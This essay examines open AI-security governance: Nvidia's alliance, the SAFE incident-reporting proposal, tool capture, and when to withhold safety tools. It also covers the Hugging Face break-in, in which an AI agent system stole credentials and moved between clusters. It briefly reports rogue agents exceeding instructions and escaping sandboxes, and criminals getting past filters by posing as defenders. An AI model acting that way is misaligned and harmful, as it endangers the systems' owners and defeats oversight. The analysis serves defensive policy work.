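Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the news of the Hugging Face break-in, to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. It had 37 founding members, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face*, and Nvidia counted more than 120 by 4 August. Members include Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not members at the launch, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that neither they nor Meta had joined by October.

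Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out because he worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation*. That reason explains Google's and OpenAI's absence less well. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both had just signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, and that Anthropic had not.

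None of the three objects to shared security work in general. All of them joined Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced a month earlier to find and fix flaws in open-source software. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* also lists them as founding sponsors of that coalition. The new alliance, unlike Akrites, also has a political message, which a company that wants better security tools may not want to endorse. In its launch announcement, the alliance asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that with Washington discussing new laws, Nvidia was trying "to get ahead of the conversation".

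#### What it has produced

Much of the alliance's output so far consists of its members' own projects. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, and lists garak among its tools. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for software bugs and debate whether the bugs they find are real. Hugging Face's contribution, a safe file format for model weights, went to a different foundation. Listing a tool doesn't by itself give the alliance any say over the tool's official version. In practice, the alliance may have little control over many of these tools.

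The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting incidents in which AI agents do something they shouldn't, is more of a joint product. Its drafters included contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Under the draft, a member would tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data, report the incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The exchange would look for recurring failures and publish tests and recommended settings to prevent them.

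The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, and says that SAFE is for learning, not enforcement. A company is more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't be made public. But SAFE would apply only to organisations that choose to join. If it had existed in July, Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report anything unless it had joined.

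#### Who decides

Shimel (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home*, pointed out that the alliance had announced no charter, independent board, technical committee or funding model at its launch. He welcomed the project but argued that it would remain Nvidia's initiative, even if all its code were open, if Nvidia continued to fund, brand and direct it. He also noted the awkward fact that Nvidia warns against depending on a few AI companies that themselves depend on Nvidia for chips.

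Nvidia transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, thought the only real question was why Nvidia hadn't done so from the start. He expected companies to contribute more readily now. The Linux Foundation vets applicants, and Weatherford said in October that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting. He added that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this".

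The alliance can therefore exclude people from membership, but not from tools that are already public. Anyone can comment on the SAFE draft or propose changes to it, but control over the draft depends on who accepts or rejects those changes. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has links for joining and commenting but no information about who votes. Under the SAFE draft, governance would be independent, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That is a good aim, and a list of seats and voting rules would make it easier to judge.

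#### Its critics

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* quotes two people who doubt that the alliance will achieve much. Gene Moody of Action1 argues that anyone running an open model on their own machine can remove its safety controls. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says that many such initiatives try to set industry standards before governments pass laws. The article also quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, who wants the main model developers to join the alliance and wants agreed rules about who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions.

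Moody's point is true, but it limits the alliance less than it seems to. Tools such as agent identity checks protect the systems a rogue agent might attack, and they can work even if the attacker has removed every safeguard from its own model. Strand's point is harder to answer because Nvidia largely agrees with him about the timing. But an industry standard that comes before a law isn't necessarily bad. It might be the only standard for years, and a later law could borrow the parts that worked.

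### Capture and legitimacy

Capture happens when an organisation that is supposed to serve everyone ends up serving the companies it depends on. Suppose a shared scanner runs 500 attacks, and 40 of them succeed against the main sponsor's chatbot, a failure rate of 8%. The sponsor employs most of the maintainers, who decide that 30 of those 40 attacks are out of date and remove them. The chatbot's failure rate drops to about 2%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

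Nobody in this example has to be dishonest, because old attacks do need clearing out and engineers notice the problems that affect their own employer. A sponsor can also shape a tool through the tests its engineers never get round to writing. Open development makes the removals easier to spot, because outsiders can read the history of changes and rerun the old version, but it doesn't reveal which tests are missing because nobody wrote them.

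Nvidia's interest in the alliance is a little different. It earns most of its money from chips, so any one chatbot's score matters less to it than whether governments restrict open models, which could reduce demand for chips. Evidence about whether open models are safe is therefore the most open to suspicion. Cognition, a member that makes AI coding agents, contributed a test of the risks in models derived from open-source ones, and Nvidia reports that further training can reduce those risks. This may well be right, but it is also the result the alliance wanted. It would be more convincing if a group with nothing to gain repeated the test.

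A steward that kept industry out completely might also write tests that labs would not accept. Suppose an independent institute did not know what labs' training systems look like and wrote a test of how well labs contain their AI agents. The labs could call the test unrealistic, perhaps correctly, and ignore it. Similarly, according to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE's chances are unclear without OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies also have the incident records and engineers that a good test needs.

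One way to use companies' expertise without letting them control a safety tool is to have them supply attacks, data and staff, while people whose own systems aren't tested decide what counts as passing. Handing Petri to a nonprofit is a step in this direction. SAFE would invite government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). That protects it from political interference, but it also denies control to the people with the strongest claim to speak for the public. The American nuclear industry's self-policing worked partly because a federal regulator could take away an operator's licence, a power that observers would not have.

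A safety test could be free of any sponsor's influence and still lack legitimacy because the people it affects haven't consented to it. SAFE's proposed members include model developers, business customers, security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards bodies, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The list doesn't mention consumer groups. This omission matters little when the question is whether an agent broke out of its sandbox, since engineers can settle that. It matters more for a classifier that labels jokes as harassment, because people disagree about the values involved and engineers can't settle that disagreement.

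### Ostrom's principles and maintainers' time

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described villages, irrigation groups and fisheries that had managed shared resources successfully for generations under their own rules. Her examples contradicted what many people once thought, which was that users of a shared resource such as a pasture would ruin it unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it. She found eight principles that the long-lasting arrangements tended to have in common.

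The maintainers of a safety tool need protection from overload, even though the software itself doesn't wear out with use. A maintainer who has 20 hours a week for bug reports and spends half an hour on each can handle 40. If users send 100 a week, the backlog grows by 60 every week. AI is making this worse, because automated systems can produce reports far faster than people can read them. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It said that maintainers faced an unprecedented number of security findings.

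Ostrom's principles carry over fairly well if the shared resource is the maintainers' time:

| Ostrom's principle | What it might mean for a safety tool |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | Anyone can use the tool, but only approved people can change the official version |
| **Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits** | Companies that send the most reports supply reviewers |
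| **Users help to make the rules** | Small users get a vote as well as sponsors |
| **Monitoring** | The project publishes how long reports wait and whose get attention first |
| **Graduated sanctions** | A careless reporter gets a warning, then has to supply logs, then loses access |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Someone other than the original reviewer can quickly reconsider a rejected test |
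| **Freedom to organise** | Governments and sponsors let the project run itself |
| **Smaller groups within larger ones** | Each tool has its own team, under one foundation |

Inspect Evals already has clear boundaries because it accepts code only from approved contributors. Users who send logs with their bug reports also do part of the maintainers' work. Shimel's plan for the Open Secure AI Alliance fits the last principle. He wanted one foundation with separate teams for areas such as agent identity and incident response, because he thought that if several existing foundations split the work, nobody would be responsible for making sure the parts worked together.

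The comparison is limited because Ostrom's farmers mostly knew each other, expected to stay, and would go hungry if the canal silted up. A company can use a scanner for years without its maintainers knowing, and can switch to another if the scanner decays. Shame and warnings won't have much effect on a user nobody can identify. The principle that costs should be in line with benefits may be the hardest to apply, because a permissive licence gives the maintainers no way to charge the company that gains the most.

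Maintainers can at least choose whom to answer first. A project might promise a reply within two days to companies that lend it an engineer, and within two weeks to everyone else. That would encourage contributions without denying anyone the tool. It would also give the largest companies the quickest answers, so the project would need to answer reports of dangerous flaws first, whoever sent them.

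## Misuse of released tools and the case for withholding them

The maintainers of a free safety tool can't control who downloads it, though they can choose whose questions to answer first. Some of the people who download it will be criminals or censors. An owner can keep the tool private to prevent misuse, but that also keeps it from everyone who would have used it well. Whether withholding the tool is justified depends on the kind of harm, how bad it could get and who needs the tool.

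### Four ways a safety tool can do harm

Attackers can use a tool to learn about a defence, as some did with antivirus software. VirusTotal, a free website owned by Google, checks a file against dozens of antivirus programs. In 2014 the magazine Wired reported that the security researcher Brandon Dixon had watched hackers, some apparently working for governments, use the site to test whether those programs would catch their malware. Dixon could see them only because they had to use VirusTotal's own servers and could not run a private copy.

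A screening tool can also be used for censorship. Netsweeper, a Canadian company, makes web filters that schools use to block pornography. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that internet providers in countries including Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen were using Netsweeper's filters to block political and news sites. An AI classifier that follows a written policy is even more flexible, because a censor only has to replace "harassment" in the policy with "criticism of the government". If the system also records who wrote each flagged message, it works as a surveillance tool too.

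Methods that make a model obey its owner work whatever the owner wants. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. This case was small and clumsy, and people noticed at once. The larger fear is that a ruler could replace soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an order, with AI systems that never would. No such case is publicly known. It would differ from a filter that lets through what it should block, because the method would be working as designed.

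Finally, safety work can make models more capable or easier to sell. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Testers who want to see the best a model can do may tell it to "think step by step", which improves its performance on many tasks. Developers have since built this instruction into some products. A much bigger example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer.

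### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 for safety reasons, and he defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, since people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He wanted to get it working so that people could study the failures and build something better.

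Safety researchers had developed a method that worked well enough for OpenAI to use it in products, including ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

In the comments under Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where it appeared, argued that this was a serious drawback. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. No other lab focused on capabilities had set up the same kind of training, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

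Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was designed for conversation and easy for many people to try, before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

The evidence on this point is thin. OpenAI released one model without full RLHF and then a similar one with it, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences. Others pointed out that the two models' training data might also have differed. A critic later cited Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, as an example of what companies got without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". That would be good evidence for Habryka's side if Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess.

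Once the two sides compared numbers, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence by one or two weeks, or by less than one if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, and so should be given three to five times the weight. If the effect grew in proportion, Christiano's estimate would rise to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

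Christiano separately guessed that he himself had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or helped make AI more dangerous. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, so he can't discount the harm because RLHF was bound to happen and still take full credit for the safety research it made possible.

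Christiano also argues that if safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would have risen more suddenly when they realized their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he would rather reach that stage gradually.

In most of the guesses, the research sped up AI progress by days or weeks, with a small chance of something much worse. Nobody in the exchange quantified the benefits, which depend on how much later safety work needed RLHF. Based on these guesses, I would not call the research a mistake. But a safety researcher who expects a method to make products much better shouldn't assume that its effect on AI progress will be small just because the method is meant for safety.

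### What an owner has to believe

To justify keeping a tool private, an owner has to believe four things:

1. Releasing it would help attackers.
2. It would help them more than it helped defenders.
3. Keeping it private would stop them from getting it, or something just as good.
4. Keeping it private would cost less than the harm it prevented.

All four have to be true. An owner who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only 41% sure of the whole argument. Pointing to one possible misuse therefore isn't enough to justify withholding a tool. Withholding it could still be right, because a 41% chance of preventing a catastrophe could be worth a great deal.

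Nearly any safety tool would help some attacker a little, so what matters is how much it adds to what that person could already do. A scanner full of well-known jailbreaks adds very little for a skilled attacker, who has read the same forums as its developers, though it may save a beginner some time. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more worrying because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a good numerical test could guide someone trying to build a system with the capability it measures.

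Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that outsiders find. Suppose a private filter stops 90% of attacks, and its owner then publishes it. Attackers study it, and for three months it stops only 70%. Outside researchers study it too, and their suggestions then raise the figure to 97%.

| | Attacks that get through in 3 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
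|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter stays private** | 300 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| **Owner publishes it** | 900 | 1,170 | 1,530 |

Release comes out ahead after about a year. The bad start is acceptable if the attacks are attempts to post spam, but not if each successful attack could kill thousands of people. If nobody maintains the filter, it stays at 70% and never improves, so an owner who can't pay for upkeep has a weaker case for release.

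### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy only works until someone else finds the same thing. The closest we have to good data on how soon that happens is for software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private stock of such flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data that same year and put the rate at up to about 20%. Nearly three quarters of the flaws would stay secret for five years at the lower rate, but only about a third would at the higher one.

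Both estimates come from a time when people had to look for flaws mostly by hand. AI models can now scan code far faster, as they did for the Apache Software Foundation, so such secrets probably don't last as long.

Ideas in AI can also spread quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By August two young researchers had built their own version. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 wasn't a safety tool, but the episode suggests that secrecy may gain only a few months when other competent people know how to build what is being withheld. Christiano makes the same point about RLHF, calling it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope nobody uses a method because nobody thought of it.

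A delay of a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses the time. A company that finds a new way past everyone's filters has good reason to keep quiet while it warns the other developers, but much less reason once they have fixed the problem.

A student project won't reproduce a dataset that specialists spent two years assembling with information few people can access. The premise that secrecy works is therefore more plausible for collections of expert knowledge than for clever ideas, which are much easier to rediscover.

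### What secrecy costs

Withholding a tool deprives people who would have used it and prevents outsiders from checking whether it works. A company that says its private filter stops 99% of attacks may have tested only the attacks it thought of. Outsiders with access to the filter would find others, as well as harmless messages that it blocks by mistake, which the company may have little reason to count.

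But outside scrutiny doesn't always require public release. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what its models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. The owner of a sensitive tool can likewise ask outsiders to review it privately. The owner picks the reviewers, though, so it helps if they can publish their findings without its approval.

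Suppose publishing a dataset of dangerous information has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and that the attack would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million. If publication saves each of 20 labs the $100,000 it would spend applying for access, the benefit is $2 million and the owner should keep the dataset private. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 million and the owner should publish.

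Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. When the estimates are that poor, it makes sense to give more weight to whether a mistake could be undone. That favours secrecy, because the owner can't undo a release.

### Hugging Face and the filters

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known recent example of a safety measure hindering a defender. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent system entered through its dataset-processing systems, took login credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the break-in partly because it used a language model to sort its security alerts.

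Hugging Face staff tried to use closed models to analyze the record of the attack, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack material. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on the company's own systems, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the filters had not blocked the requests.

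The company advised defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Other people used it as one anyway. According to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that limiting American models on such tasks made the country less competitive. ECNS is a Chinese state news outlet and had good reason to welcome the story. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further than the company's report and argued that open models were the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already had. He may well be right, but his company's business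 is hosting open models.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that the providers are reluctant to relax their filters because criminals in recent attacks had persuaded models to help by pretending to do legitimate defence work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, suggested that labs should control who gets which abilities, instead of refusing everyone or dropping the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar after the incident by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users.

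This single case shows that filters can lock a legitimate defender out of closed models when it most needs them, and that an open model was good enough for at least one company to manage without them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later, longer report of 23 pages, so the wider account doesn't rest on the victim's word alone.

Published cases of blocked defenders can't show whether the filters do more harm than good. Suppose the filters turn away 50 defenders and 5,000 criminals in a month. Some of the defenders will write about it but none of the criminals will, so every published case would involve a blocked defender even if the filters were working very well. The attack came out of OpenAI's own testing and not from a customer, so it is little evidence of how many customers the public filters stop.

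Hugging Face was also unusually able to help itself because it employs people who run large models for a living. Readers who commented on its disclosure disagreed about how much hardware a smaller organisation would need to do the same, and a hospital might not have anybody who could set it up. A phone number that gets the hospital approved within the hour could be more useful to it than being free to download a model.

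### Helping a rival to be safe

A Chinese company's free model helped an American company defend itself, which counts against the view that rival countries should keep useful AI tools from each other. The usual precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States also benefited when the Soviets fitted these locks.

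The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this and related history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that the technology itself affects whether rivals can share it. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing anything important about the weapons. More complicated safety technology is harder to share because engineers on both sides have to work together closely enough to pick up practical knowledge that isn't in the documents. That takes trust, and it gives each side more chances to learn things the other wants to hide.

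RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cautiously applies the precedent to AI. It warns that efforts to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents may be a safer subject than technical work. The warning is reasonable, because RLHF made chatbots much more useful. A lock on a warhead might lead its owner to keep more weapons ready to fire, which is a form of risk compensation, but it doesn't make the weapons more powerful.

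Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly from British and American institutions, looked at the problem in more detail. They ask whether working with a rival on a given area of AI safety would:

- advance the most capable AI systems in general
- help the rival to catch up
- reveal sensitive information
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

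They apply these questions to four areas. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, do well because they mostly consist of what everybody already knows. The main danger is that a country bends the standard to suit its own companies. Methods for verifying claims, such as how much computing a developer used to train a model, also do fairly well. A country can check a claim without learning much else, though inspectors in a data centre might notice how its security works. A rival that helped design the method might build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people who find flaws.

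They see more risk in shared infrastructure and in evaluations. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train other models. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks may require details of those networks. The most sensitive part of an evaluation can be the technique for getting a model to do its best, because a rival can use it to improve its own models.

The paper offers careful judgements, not measurements. It compares the risks of cooperation across areas but leaves the benefits for others to study, so it can't show where cooperation would be most worthwhile. Its ranking also hides large differences within each area. The researchers class Inspect, the UK government's testing framework, as infrastructure, one of the harder areas for cooperation, but say it probably doesn't reveal sensitive information. They also see little danger in cooperating on tests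 for false or biased answers.

Rivals can usually get any tool that is public, so a government that wants to keep a safety tool from a rival has to withhold it from almost everyone. Anyone in Beijing can download Inspect, for example, and anyone in New York can download GLM-5.2.

### A way to sort tools

These arguments suggest a procedure for an owner who is deciding what to release:

1. Compare the worst plausible misuse with what the same people could do without the tool. If the tool adds little, publish it.
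2. If it adds a lot, ask whether the damage could be repaired and how quickly defenders could adapt. If they could recover, and many of them need the tool, publish it after giving them time to prepare.
3. If the damage would be permanent, keep the tool private. Find out who needs it for defence and arrange their access before they have an emergency.

Applied to three tools, it gives these results:

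| | What misuse adds | Can people recover? | Who needs it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation framework** | Little | Usually | Every developer and tester | Publish |
| **Classifier for everyday abuse** | Some help to spammers and censors | Mostly, if someone keeps updating it | Many platforms with small safety teams | Publish, with its failure rates |
| **Hazardous test dataset** | Possibly expert help with a weapon | No | A few labs and government institutes | Keep private and run tests for others |

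Someone could use an evaluation framework to measure progress towards a harmful system, but a competent programmer could write a basic version in a few days. The dangerous part is the test questions, which their owner can store separately from the framework. The Inspect framework works with both private and public tests, so publishing it doesn't oblige anyone to publish a test.

The decision is harder for the classifier. Attackers will practise on a released copy, so its owner needs a budget for updates. But two points favour release: keeping the classifier private would do little to stop censorship, since a government can buy or train its own filter, and a small forum with two volunteer moderators may have no alternative. The case for withholding is stronger for a classifier that has nearly identical code but is meant to stop a powerful model from helping with biological weapons. Few outsiders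 need that filter, a single failure could be terrible, and the owner can let chosen experts attack it without giving them a copy.

The worst case for the hazardous dataset is bad enough to justify withholding it, even if that causes considerable inconvenience. Publication could also spoil the test if developers trained on the questions. The owner can instead run the test on other people's models and report the score. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure systems that let people evaluate a model while keeping the test data private.

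Another option is to publish a safer substitute. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released WMDP, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They removed sensitive material before release, so the questions test closely related knowledge rather than the most dangerous facts. A developer can run it without permission. The substitution makes the test somewhat less accurate, because a model could know the related facts but not the dangerous ones.

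A tool's owner shouldn't be the only one to decide whether to withhold it, because the owner may profit from the decision. A company that sells access to its tools earns more if it judges them too dangerous to give away, while a chip company earns more if it judges its tools safe to release. Someone with no stake in the decision should review it when it is made and again every year or so, because a dataset that was dangerous in 2026 may contain nothing by 2028 that an attacker couldn't get from an ordinary chatbot.
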